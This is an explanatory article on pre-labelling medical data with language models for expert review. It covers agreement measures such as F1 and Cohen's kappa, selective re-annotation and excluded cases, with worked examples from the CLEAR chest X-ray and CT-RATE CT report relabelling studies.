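# Pre-labelling medical data with language models for expert review: agreement checks, selective re-annotation and excluded cases

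## Medical reference labels and where a language model enters

In a labelled medical dataset, each item, such as an X-ray image or the written report on it, has short answers to a fixed list of questions. Researchers use these datasets to train and test systems that read scans or clinical text. Until recently, the answers came from experts working by hand or from programs that searched the text for set phrases. Dataset builders now often begin with pre-labelling, in which a language model (a program that reads and produces text) labels every item before an expert reviews any. The expert then spends time mainly on items where the model's answer conflicts with another answer.

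A chest X-ray report might read, "Small left pleural effusion, decreased since yesterday. Cannot exclude early pneumonia at the left base. Heart size normal." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A person or program turning this report into data might enter "pleural effusion: present", "pneumonia: uncertain" and "enlarged heart: absent". The radiologist did not mention the ribs, so "rib fracture" would be "absent" or "not mentioned", depending on the dataset's conventions. Each entry is a label, and the reference label is the one people finally treat as correct when they train or score a system.

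### The price of expert labels

Judging such entries takes medical training, and the people who have it have little time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the UK's shortfall of radiology consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecast that it would reach 40% by 2030.

Expert labelling also costs more than labelling by language model. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, timed eight radiologists who together labelled 2,923 CT reports on suspected blood clots in the lung. The work took 32.8 hours, about 40 seconds a report, and cost roughly €1,230 in wages. Language models working alone cost €2.60 on average for the same reports. On average, the models filled in all 14 fields correctly in 85% of reports, compared with 95% for the radiologists. The models' average includes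 some very small models, and GPT-4.1-mini, one of the better models tested, reached 96%.

### Reference labels as estimates

Even an expensive label can be wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish *y*\*, the answer a conscientious physician would give, from *ŷ*, the reference label that estimates it. They studied MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether systems can compute medical risk scores from patient notes, whose original labels were based on facts that GPT-4 extracted. When a newer model recomputed the scores without seeing those labels, at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were found to be probably wrong, or to answer a question that the note could not settle. Most of that figure depends on one model's judgement of another's. Physicians recomputed the scores for 50 of the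 sharpest disagreements, and their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10.

An estimate also needs a target, which for a chest X-ray can be either what the report states or what the image shows. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared a radiologist who read only the summaries of 500 reports with the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the images. In 65 studies, pleural effusion was positive in the text and negative on the image. The reporting radiologists had earlier films and wrote phrases like "decreased" effusion, while radiologists who saw only the current image saw too little fluid to call. The invented report above has this form, so "pleural effusion: present" is right for its text and may be wrong for its image. In 101 studies, an enlarged heart was visible but unreported, partly because radiologists in intensive care do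 not keep repeating a known finding. Across 12 findings, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) found that 469 of 794 positive labels from images (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of 618 positive labels from reports (40%) were negative on the images.

Even experts looking at the same image often disagree. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five radiologists marked atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, as present in 32 of those 500 studies and absent in 200, but they disagreed on the other 268. Some of this disagreement comes from the labels themselves. In *CheXthought* (2026), readers agreed poorly on "Pleural Other", an umbrella term for thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring, because they tended to name the particular change instead. When two radiologists rechecked the public labels of 120 chest X-rays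 for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they objected most often to labels for subtle findings, on which radiologists already differ. An expert's objection to a label is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1

Suppose 1,000 reports, of which 100 have the reference label "effusion: present". A labeller under test gives these counts:

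| | Reference label: present | Reference label: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller: present | 80 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| Labeller: absent | 20 (false negatives) | 870 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the reference: 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Sensitivity is the share of the present cases that the labeller finds, here 80 of 100. Specificity is the share of the absent cases that it correctly leaves alone, 870 of 900, or about 97%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of "present" labels that are right (80 of 110, or 73%):

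F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 30 + 20) = 0.76

The F1 formula does not include the 870 true negatives, which is its main advantage for rare findings. A labeller that wrote "absent" on every report would have 90% accuracy here but an F1 of zero. In practice, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) found in *Who labels best?* that a rule-based program had an accuracy of 98.5% but an F1 of only 0.81 on the CT reports about lung clots.

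### Training on labels and testing against them

All four measures are calculated against the reference label, so if that label is wrong in a test set, a correct answer counts as a mistake. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the size of this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a disease, and a diagnostic system identifies all of them with no false positives. A language model supplies the reference labels. It also identifies all the sick patients, but its specificity is 90%, so it labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones as diseased. The test set then contains 1,900 patients labelled positive, of whom the diagnostic system flags 1,000, so its measured sensitivity is about 53%. On MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues found that scoring against the original labels understated the accuracy of leading models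 of early 2026 by 16 to 23 percentage points.

In a training set, the same error changes the model being trained. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, under identical conditions except that one was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the 50 cases that physicians had labelled, both copies began at 28% accuracy. The copy trained on the original labels ended at 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels ended at 51.9%. Those cases were the most disputed in the benchmark, which exaggerates the gap. On 887 test cases, scored against the recomputed labels, the gap was 8.7 points.

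Dataset builders can hold training and test sets to different standards. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with automatic labels for training, but used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference for 500 test studies. They considered an earlier public benchmark, ChestX-ray14, problematic because a program had also labelled its test set.

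Excluding cases causes a different problem. When Irvin and colleagues ignored the uncertain labels during training, their system ranked enlarged hearts less accurately than when they treated "uncertain" as a separate answer (0.828 against 0.854, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of the ignored cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and the system was not trained on them. Dropping such cases from a test set doesn't change the system, but the score no longer covers them.

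### From rules to written instructions

The program that produced the Stanford training labels, also known as CheXpert, applies rules in three stages. It searches the summary of a report for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and then merges the mentions into one label per condition. If any mention of a condition is positive, the label is positive. The program checks for uncertainty before negation because the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung) would otherwise trigger a negation rule.

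Rule-based labellers fail on wording that their developers did not foresee. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* notes that the rule-based labels of ChestX-ray14 proved much less accurate than first reported. CheXpert had no rule to match "cannot be entirely excluded". In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a labeller instead. They started from BERT, an early language model that developers adapt to a task by further training, trained it to reproduce CheXpert's output, and then refined it on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. On 687 reports from another collection, MIMIC-CXR, its F1 was 0.798, against 0.743 for CheXpert. One radiologist scored against another reached 0.805, so the test left little room for any labeller to show further improvement. CheXbert labelled 190,460 reports in about 18 minutes on one graphics processor, whereas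 a radiologist taking 40 seconds a report would need some 2,100 hours.

A general language model needs no training on labelled reports. The user writes instructions that list the conditions and define the permitted answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared all three generations on 100 reports in *CLEAR*, a system for grading machine-written radiology reports. For conditions that were present, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 0.805, CheXbert 0.695 and CheXpert 0.674. For conditions that were absent, GPT-4o with plain instructions scored 0.476, below CheXpert's 0.522, while a smaller open model with five worked examples in its instructions reached 0.744. In *Who labels best?*, Fink and colleagues used more regular CT reports and measured 0.98 for the best language models and 0.92 for radiologists, judging both against the report text rather than the scan. Stronger models have since replaced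 all of these.

### Three ways to divide the work

A language model can check labels that already exist. For the training data of CLEAR, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel reports that a radiologist had labelled years before, and an expert then settled the conditions where the two disagreed. The recomputation of MedCalc-Bench used the same approach, but physicians reviewed a sample of the largest differences.

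The model can also write a first draft for experts to correct. Jiang and colleagues did this for a separate test set, CLEAR-Bench. Models proposed details such as the severity and location of each finding, and radiologists rated and revised them. How much this helps depends on the quality of the draft. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), most of the radiologists reviewing a case disagreed with the suggested labels in 619 of 1,000 cases. Votes of "agree mostly" were treated as disagreement in that count because the radiologists had not used the two categories consistently.

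The third arrangement needs no earlier labels. Builders run two automatic labellers, accept the labels on which both agree, and ask experts to settle the rest. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) did this in *DermArtifactDB* for 20,211 close-up photographs of skin lesions from three public collections. The labellers checked each photograph for seven distractions, including hairs, gel bubbles, ruler marks and dark corners, which makes 141,477 yes-or-no decisions. One labeller was a set of detectors, mostly classical image processing, that voted in threes. The other was a neural network. Neither was a language model, but the division of work is the same.

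In the largest collection, ISIC-2019, the two labellers differed on 8,925 of 133,000 decisions (6.71%). A dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher reviewed these with both predictions in view. Reviewing only the differences saves work but misses errors on which both labellers agree. The smallest collection, PH2, gives an idea of how many, because experts labelled all 200 of its images. The labellers differed on 57 of 1,400 decisions there and agreed on the other 1,343, of which 74 (5.51%) contradicted the experts. PH2 is small and unbalanced (184 of its images have dark corners), so the exact rate may not apply to other collections. In ISIC-2019, the reviewers also checked a random 3,990 agreed decisions and corrected 110 (2.76%). At that rate, about 3,400 of the collection's 124,075 agreed decisions would be wrong. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues caution that the labels "should not be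 interpreted as absolute ground truth".

### The procedure in order

Where a dataset already has labels, the work runs through six steps. The invented chest X-ray report can serve again.

1. Label. The model reads every report and gives each condition a model label. For pneumonia it might give "uncertain".
2. Compare. A script sets the model label beside the original label, the one the item already carries from a person or an earlier program. If the original label for pneumonia is "absent", the item is a discrepancy. If both labels for effusion are "present", it is an agreed item, whether right or wrong. An agreed item on which both labels are wrong in the same way is a shared error.
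3. Route. Discrepancies go to an expert, and agreed items pass through unread. This is selective re-annotation.
4. Review. The expert decides each discrepancy, either in blind review, without sight of the two labels, or with one or both on the screen, at the risk of anchoring, the pull of a label already shown.
5. Exclude. Some builders apply an exclusion rule that removes items which look too confused to settle, for instance reports with many discrepancies. In CLEAR this happened before the review, to spare the radiologist's time.
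6. Release. The expert's decisions and the unread agreed labels become the reference labels, usually side by side in one file. Builders can add an audit sample, a random draw of agreed or excluded items for experts to label, to estimate the errors there. They can also keep the provenance visible: Ye and colleagues published their labels as they stood before and after the physicians' decisions, together with the data that had determined which cases the physicians saw.

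## A complete example: relabelling chest X-ray reports for CLEAR

CLEAR, the system for grading machine-written radiology reports, first labels each of 13 conditions as present, absent or unclear according to the report. Jiang and colleagues wanted small open models that could do this step, and they needed reports with dependable labels to train them.

### The original labels

Jiang and colleagues set out to correct the labels in MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Rule-based programs labelled the 227,827 reports that go with the images. To test those programs, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 2019) had a radiologist with eight years' experience label 687 reports by hand. They chose the reports so that even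 rare conditions would appear often enough, which left few normal ones. The radiologist marked "No Finding" on 30 of the 687 (4%), whereas the programs mark it on about a third of the collection.

Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024) later published the radiologist's labels and the guideline in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*. Each condition has one of four values: positive ("A large pleural effusion"), negative ("No pneumothorax"), uncertain ("The cardiac size cannot be evaluated"), or blank if the report does not mention it. Going by the number of mentions of each condition, about 6,700 of the 8,931 entries (75%) are blank.

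Jiang and colleagues discussed these labels with a radiologist and found two faults. Some conditions mentioned in the reports had no label, and the distinction between "negative" and "unmentioned" was unclear. A radiologist who writes "Lungs are clear" has ruled out a range of lung conditions without naming any. One labeller might enter "negative" for each, while another might leave them all blank.

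*Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels* (Park, Sayres and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence of missing labels. Three radiologists settled 1,378 labels on which a rule-based program and Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, disagreed. For 263 of these, the single radiologist had also labelled the report. Fewer than half of those labels matched the new ones, and in 87% of the disagreements the single radiologist had left the entry blank. Many of the blanks were probably oversights, because Park and colleagues had found their cases by searching for key terms, so each report contained a relevant word. The three radiologists also had to choose one of the four values every time, so they could not leave a blank by default. However, the program and Med-PaLM 2 had disagreed on all 263 labels, so the error rate across all 687 reports is probably much lower.

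### GPT-4o's labels and the cap of five

Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original guideline, had it label the reports again and flagged the discrepancies. They then excluded any report with more than five discrepancies among its 13 conditions, both to reduce the radiologist's workload and because they believed that so much disagreement often points to "deeper interpretive ambiguities or quality issues in the original reports". They acknowledge that this rule "introduces potential bias" but say they preferred a high-quality subset to correcting every report.

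Excluding these reports clearly saves work, but the belief about ambiguous reports is harder to accept because Jiang and colleagues present no examination of the discarded reports. A clear report can also have six discrepancies. For example, "Lungs are clear" bears on atelectasis, consolidation, oedema, lung lesion, lung opacity and pneumonia. If GPT-4o labels all six "negative" and the original radiologist left them blank, that one sentence puts the report over the cap. This assumes that "negative" against blank counted as a discrepancy, which Jiang and colleagues don't specify, though it was one of the faults they set out to fix. A report that the original radiologist labelled carelessly would also exceed the cap, even though it would be among those most in need of correction.

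GPT-4o's mistakes also add discrepancies. When Jiang and colleagues later tested it, its F1 for absent conditions was 0.815 with all conditions pooled, compared with 0.952 for the much older CheXbert. That test used different instructions from the relabelling, so the result is only weak evidence that some reports exceeded the cap because of the model's mistakes.

### What the radiologist re-annotated

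One radiologist carried out a blind review of the remaining reports, reading the text without the images. The curation took about a month.

Early rounds of the work showed that the four original values were too coarse. Cautious radiologists tended to choose "uncertain" where others chose "positive" for the same wording. Jiang and colleagues replaced the values with five levels of certainty, and asked separately whether the report mentioned the condition explicitly. They later merged the five levels into three classes for training:

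| Level | Example from the instructions | Final class |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently present | "A small right pleural effusion." | Positive |
| Likely present | "Likely reflecting compressive atelectasis." | Positive |
| Neutral | "The cardiac size cannot be evaluated." | Unclear |
| Likely absent | "Heart size is normal though increased." | Negative |
| Confidently absent | "No pneumothorax." | Negative |

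Hedged wording is now more likely to count as positive. Under the original guideline, a cautious labeller could have marked the "likely" atelectasis as uncertain.

It is less clear how many labels the radiologist reviewed. Jiang and colleagues write in the main text that the radiologist "re-annotated only the discrepant conditions", but in the appendix they write that the radiologist re-annotated each report "from scratch". Both statements remain in the version published in November 2025.

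The two accounts describe very different datasets. The finished set has 550 reports and 7,150 labels. If the radiologist looked only at discrepancies, with at most five in a report, at most 2,750 labels (38%) come from the review. The other 62% or more are agreed items that the radiologist did not check, so any shared errors remain. If the radiologist relabelled whole reports, all 7,150 labels come from an expert who had not seen the earlier ones, and the comparison with GPT-4o was used only to select reports.

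There is evidence for each reading. The finished set has no "unmentioned" class, although most of the original labels were blank. If the radiologist saw only the discrepancies, a condition that both earlier labellers had left blank never received a level on the new scale. Someone would then have had to convert thousands of blanks to "negative" or "unclear", and Jiang and colleagues give no rule for doing so, which full relabelling would not need. But they also write in the appendix that they isolated the suspect labels for review, which fits the main text. The radiologists' instruction sheet doesn't settle the question, because it has a placeholder where the number of conditions should be.

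If the main text is right, the set also mixes two standards. A phrase like "likely atelectasis" would stay "unclear" if the labels agreed on "uncertain", but could become "positive" under the new scale if they disagreed.

### From 687 reports to 550

The appendix gives enough numbers to reconstruct most of the count:

| Reason for removal | Reports removed | Reports left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | – | 687 |
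| No findings or summary section | 2 | 685 |
| Original label "No Finding" | 30 | 655 |
| Used in the pilot round | 20 | 635 |
| GPT-4o failed to produce labels | 5 | 630 |
| No reason given | 80 | 550 |

The first two removals may be clerical, since Park and colleagues found that two of the 687 study numbers match no report in the collection. The last row is the difference between 630 and the 550 reports that Jiang and colleagues say they finished.

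How many of those 80 reports the cap removed depends on what happened to reports with no discrepancies. In the main text, Jiang and colleagues mention discarding only reports with more than five. If so, reports on which GPT-4o and the original radiologist fully agreed would have entered the training set without review, and the cap could have removed all 80, or 13% of the 630. According to the appendix, however, the review was limited to reports with "one to five" discrepancies. If Jiang and colleagues left out all the others, the 80 also include reports with no discrepancies, and the training set lost some of the easiest reports as well as the most disputed ones.

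The cap therefore removed at most 80 reports, and possibly far fewer. A tally of reports by number of discrepancies would show exactly how many, but Jiang and colleagues do not give one.

### CLEAR-Bench, the test set

The 550 reports are training data. To test the labellers, Jiang and colleagues built a separate set, CLEAR-Bench, from 100 other reports in the same collection, leaving out normal ones. Three radiologists each labelled all 13 conditions from scratch on the five-level scale. Language models drafted the details of each finding but played no part in these labels. Jiang and colleagues merged the five levels into three classes and took the majority vote. The radiologists discussed and settled the 32 of 1,300 labels that had no majority, which were spread over 25 reports. The work took three months, compared with one month for the 550 training reports.

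GPT-4o played no part in producing these labels, so its errors could not have affected the answers Jiang and colleagues scored it against. The cap did not directly affect the test set either. They drew the 100 reports at random from the test and validation portions of MIMIC-CXR-JPG, excluding normal reports and those already annotated during the curation. The radiologist never annotated the reports that the cap removed, so under the stated rules those reports could still enter CLEAR-Bench.

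Few such reports can have done so. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues counted 4,306 studies with a finding in the two portions. Subtracting the 550 training reports and the 20 pilot reports leaves about 3,740. Even if the cap removed all 80 missing reports, a random sample of 100 would contain about two of them. CLEAR-Bench therefore provides almost no evidence of how a labeller performs on the kind of report the cap excluded.

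It also shares patients with the training set. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues put every study of a patient into the test portion if the radiologist had labelled any of that patient's reports. The 687 reports and the rest of the test portion therefore come from the same 293 patients. Roughly 60 of the 100 CLEAR-Bench reports would come from that portion, and many probably concern patients whose other reports were in the training data, because Jiang and colleagues describe excluding reports rather than patients. Successive reports on one patient often repeat the same findings and wording, so the overlap may have slightly helped the trained models.

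### What training on the 550 reports changed

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models on the 550 reports, trying 360 versions of each to find good settings. The table gives the F1 scores on CLEAR-Bench, with the rule-based CheXpert program for comparison. "Average" gives each of the 13 conditions equal weight, and "pooled" counts all the labels together, so common conditions have more influence.

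| Labeller | Present, average | Present, pooled | Absent, average | Absent, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.736 | 0.910 | 0.418 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.729 | 0.905 | 0.482 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 0.694 | 0.880 | 0.413 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 0.727 | 0.905 | 0.511 | 0.953 |
| CheXpert | 0.674 | 0.888 | 0.522 | 0.948 |

For conditions that were present, training made little difference to Llama and helped Qwen somewhat. Llama's drop of 0.007 is too small to interpret. If a rare condition is present in four of the 100 reports, missing one of them lowers an otherwise perfect F1 for that condition from 1.00 to 0.86, and the 13-condition average by 0.011. But Llama's score on five common conditions fell further, from 0.880 to 0.806.

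The large gain was for absent conditions. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to expert knowledge that the models had not learned in their earlier training. Much of that knowledge may be about how to interpret a report that doesn't mention a condition. The models were instructed to answer "unclear" when a report gives no clear sign either way, but a radiologist who reads "Lungs are clear" will usually infer that pneumonia is absent. A model can learn to make such inferences from a few hundred examples. After training, both models still had a lower average for absent conditions than CheXpert.

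These scores don't measure the effect of the cap. They compare a model trained on none of these reports with one trained on 550 of them, and every trained model used the set that remained after the cap had removed reports. To isolate the cap's effect, Jiang and colleagues would need the radiologist to label the discarded reports too. They could then train one copy of a model on the 550 reports and another on 550 drawn at random from all 630, and compare the two on a test set with many high-discrepancy reports. They did not do this. They also did not train a copy on the original labels of the same 550 reports, a comparison Ye and colleagues made with MedCalc-Bench, so the benefit of the corrections is unknown too.

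A new attempt would also use a stronger model than GPT-4o. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for the same job on chest CT reports. OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-4o that Jiang and colleagues used on January 14, 2027. Another model's labels would differ from the original radiologist's in different places, so the same cap of five would remove a different set of reports.

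## Comparing the model's labels with the existing ones

The dataset builder has to decide what counts as a match before a short script can compare the two sets of labels and count the matching rows. A strict definition can send half the dataset to the expert.

### When two labels match

When the labels are categories, both labellers need the same list of permitted answers. Park and colleagues asked Med-PaLM 2 yes-or-no questions, while the older program and the reviewing radiologists used four values. In that review, 80% of the model's mistakes were on labels that the radiologists called "uncertain" and 11% were on labels they called "not mentioned". The model could not give either answer. A builder can offer the model all four values or merge them into two before comparing. Merging needs a written rule for whether "uncertain" counts as present.

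On an ordered scale, a small gap between the model's label and the existing one may be acceptable. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which used language models to find labelling errors, compared ratings from 1 to 5 and counted only gaps of more than one point as disagreements, since one reader may give a 4 where another gives a 5. Counting one-point gaps as well would have flagged over half the data.

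Numbers need to be in the same units before a script compares them. A creatinine level (a blood test of kidney function) of 1.2 mg/dL is the same result as 106 µmol/L. The script also needs a tolerance for small differences. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, sets the tolerance by how many decimals the model gives. An answer of 10.65 may be off by 0.005, and an answer of 10.7 by 0.05. If the correct value is 10.66, the answer 10.7 therefore passes while the closer answer 10.65 fails. A fixed tolerance, based on how large an error would matter to a doctor, avoids this problem.

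The date "03/04/2025" means 3 April in London and March 4 in Boston, so the script must first convert every date to one format, a form of normalisation. Whoever builds the script must then decide whether "early March 2025" matches "4 March 2025", and whether a one-day difference counts. One day rarely matters for the date of an operation in a ten-year survival study, but it matters a great deal for the time between a dose and a blood sample. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) normalised both values in each of 185 fields when scoring data extracted from endometriosis ultrasound reports.

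### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of labels compared. Suppose that a model and an earlier program both label 1,000 reports for rib fracture, a rare finding:

| | Model label: present | Model label: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Original label: present | 5 | 15 |
| Original label: absent | 15 | 965 |

The model's labels and the existing ones agree on 970 of 1,000 reports (97%). But only 35 reports are marked as showing a fracture in at least one set, and the two sets agree on just five of those. The other 965 agreements are on reports that neither set marks as showing a fracture.

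Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.97. The chance agreement, p<sub>e</sub>, is what the two would reach if each kept its own rate of "present" labels but scattered them over the reports at random. Both label 2% of reports "present", so they would agree on "present" in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of reports and on "absent" in 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Together that is 0.9608, and

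κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same 30 discrepancies concerned a finding that both labellers marked in half the reports, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.94. Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high, as one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows. In the rib fracture example, if the labellers each marked 20 reports "present" with none in common, they would agree on 96% of reports and kappa would be −0.02.

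Some statisticians think kappa corrects too much for chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa treats labellers as if they were always guessing. When a disease is rare, two experts who both recognise that most patients are healthy get little credit for agreeing, so kappa can be misleading.

Kappa can be much lower for a rare finding than for a common one, even when the labellers are equally skilled. For example, if two labellers each find 95% of the present cases, wrongly flag 1% of the absent ones, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.89 when half the reports contain the finding. It is 0.46 when one report in 100 does, and about half of their "present" labels are then false alarms. A low kappa for a rare finding is therefore a good reason to distrust the "present" labels,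 but a poor measure of the labellers' skill.

### GPT-5.4 and the labels of CT-RATE

CT-RATE is a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans from a hospital in Istanbul, each with its report. In *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024) annotated 1,000 of the reports by hand for 18 findings. They used 800 of these to fine-tune RadBERT, a small language model already trained on radiology reports, and the other 200 to check it. RadBERT then labelled the remaining 24,692 reports. A finding that a report did not mention counted as absent.

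Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues tested these labels in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*. They had GPT-5.4 read each report and mark the same 18 findings as present or absent. Unmentioned findings again counted as absent, and possible or suspected ones as present. Hamamci and colleagues give no rule for hedged findings when describing their annotation, so different handling of these findings may alone have caused some discrepancies. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues dropped duplicate reports, and Microsoft's content filter blocked another 12, which left 24,434 reports and 439,812 pairs of labels.

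The two sets of labels agreed on 96.4% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.884. For 17 of the 18 findings, kappa ranged from 0.811 for calcified artery walls to 0.986 for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges into the chest. Values above 0.80 are "almost perfect" on a conventional scale. For lymphadenopathy, the abnormal enlargement of lymph nodes, agreement was only 79.4% and kappa was 0.309. It accounted for about 5,000 of the roughly 15,900 discrepancies. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking kappa separately for each category, which would have identified this low agreement.

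Rarity does not explain the low figure for lymphadenopathy. Hamamci and colleagues' labels mark it in 26% of the training scans. Pericardial effusion, fluid around the heart, appears in only 7%, yet its kappa was 0.954.

The published agreement figures imply that the original labels marked lymphadenopathy as "present" in about 27% of reports, and GPT-5.4's labels in about 7%. In about 4,900 of the 5,000 discrepancies, only the original label was positive, while GPT-5.4 alone found lymphadenopathy in the other 100 or so. Random errors would not be so one-sided, so the two labellers were probably applying different standards.

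Yamagishi and colleagues read examples and found that some of these reports mentioned only small or "millimetric" lymph nodes. Healthy people also have lymph nodes, and a radiologist may mention them without considering them enlarged. GPT-5.4 tended to label such reports "absent", while RadBERT labelled them "present". Other discrepancies involved negated phrases, the abbreviation "LAP", or a measurement that the reader had to compare with a size limit.

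RadBERT scored an F1 of 0.97 for lymphadenopathy against Hamamci and colleagues' own annotations, so it had apparently learned the annotators' standard well. If so, the unclear distinction between mentioned and enlarged nodes came from the hand-labelled reports.

### The three review sets

A radiology fellow reviewed three samples to find out which labels were right, and a board-certified radiologist finalised the decisions. For the two samples of discrepancies, the reviewers judged whether the original label, the model label, both or neither fitted the report. For the third, they read 100 randomly chosen reports and labelled them based on the text.

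| Review set | Labels reviewed | Model label right | Original label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies on the other 17 findings | 100 | 72 | 25 |
| Discrepancies on lymphadenopathy | 100 | 91 | 8 |
| All labels in 100 random reports | 1,800 | 98.4% | 97.6% |

The reviewers chose GPT-5.4's label over the original in 72 of 97 general discrepancies (74%) and 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy discrepancies (92%). These totals exclude three general cases and one lymphadenopathy case in which they accepted both labels. On the random reports, F1 averaged over the 18 findings was 95.1% for GPT-5.4 (95% CI 91.6–98.6%) and 93.8% for the original labels (95% CI 89.8–97.8%), and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

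These results are compatible because two labellers score the same on every agreed item, right or wrong. Any difference between them comes from the discrepancies, which are a small part of the data. When there are only two possible answers,

accuracy gap = discrepancy rate × (share the model got right − share the original got right)

Discrepancies on the other 17 findings make up about 2.5% of all the labels in CT-RATE. GPT-5.4 was right in 74% of them and the older labeller in 26%, which creates a gap of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy across all labels. The review of discrepancies alone would exaggerate this gap, because GPT-5.4 was right about three times as often as the older labeller in those cases.

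The 92% figure for lymphadenopathy needs adjusting first. Yamagishi and colleagues sampled 50 discrepancies in each direction, but in nearly all discrepancies only the original label was positive. The reviewers backed GPT-5.4 in 44 of the 50 sampled cases of that kind, so 88% is a better estimate. That adds 0.9 points to the gap, for a total of about 2 points.

The gap on the random reports was only 0.8 points, or about 14 labels in 1,800, while the calculation predicts about 37. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, since discrepancies tend to cluster and the sample had only 100 reports. The review method may also explain some of it, because choosing between two labels is a different task from labelling a report from scratch.

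The results of Park and colleagues' review were even more lopsided. Of 1,378 discrepancies, Med-PaLM 2 was right on 66%, the rule-based program on 19%, and neither on 15%. Yet for most findings, the program's labels agreed with a radiologist's on more than 90% of reports. The results also varied by finding. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the program was right in 36 of 53 discrepancies and Med-PaLM 2 in 14. Replacing every disputed label with the model's would therefore have made the consolidation labels worse.

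### Voting across models

Labels can also come from a majority vote of several models. Yamagishi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 on the same reports with the same instructions as GPT-5.4, and accepted whichever answer at least two of the three models gave. The vote reached an F1 of 96.0% on the random reports, compared with 95.1%, 94.6% and 94.5% for the individual models. Its kappa against the radiologists was above 0.80 for all 18 findings, up from 17 with GPT-5.4 alone.

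Voting reduced errors, but by much less than it could in theory. The three models were wrong on 1.6%, 1.8% and 2.1% of the 1,800 labels. If their mistakes were independent, two of them would be wrong together on about 0.1%, or two labels. The vote was wrong on 1.4%, about 25 labels, so the models mostly made mistakes on the same labels, either because the wording misled all of them or because the radiologists' own decision was debatable.

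Two of the three models came from the same company, so they may have shared more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from one developer, or built on the same base design, share more of their errors. It also found this for more accurate models, so voting may become less useful as models improve.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model, because weaker models that share a mistake can outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

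The strongest evidence for voting comes from combining different kinds of system. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) used voting to label radiology reports for lesions that a scan had revealed by accident. It combined GPT-4o and an open model, each given two sets of instructions, with two smaller text classifiers trained for the task. For lesions that needed follow-up, voting had an F1 of 0.830, compared with 0.727 for the best single model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested the idea on ten benchmarks. Groups of models selected for their diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten, but the gain was sometimes small. On one test of common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 8.0 to 7.8 per 100.

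### Voting across runs of one model

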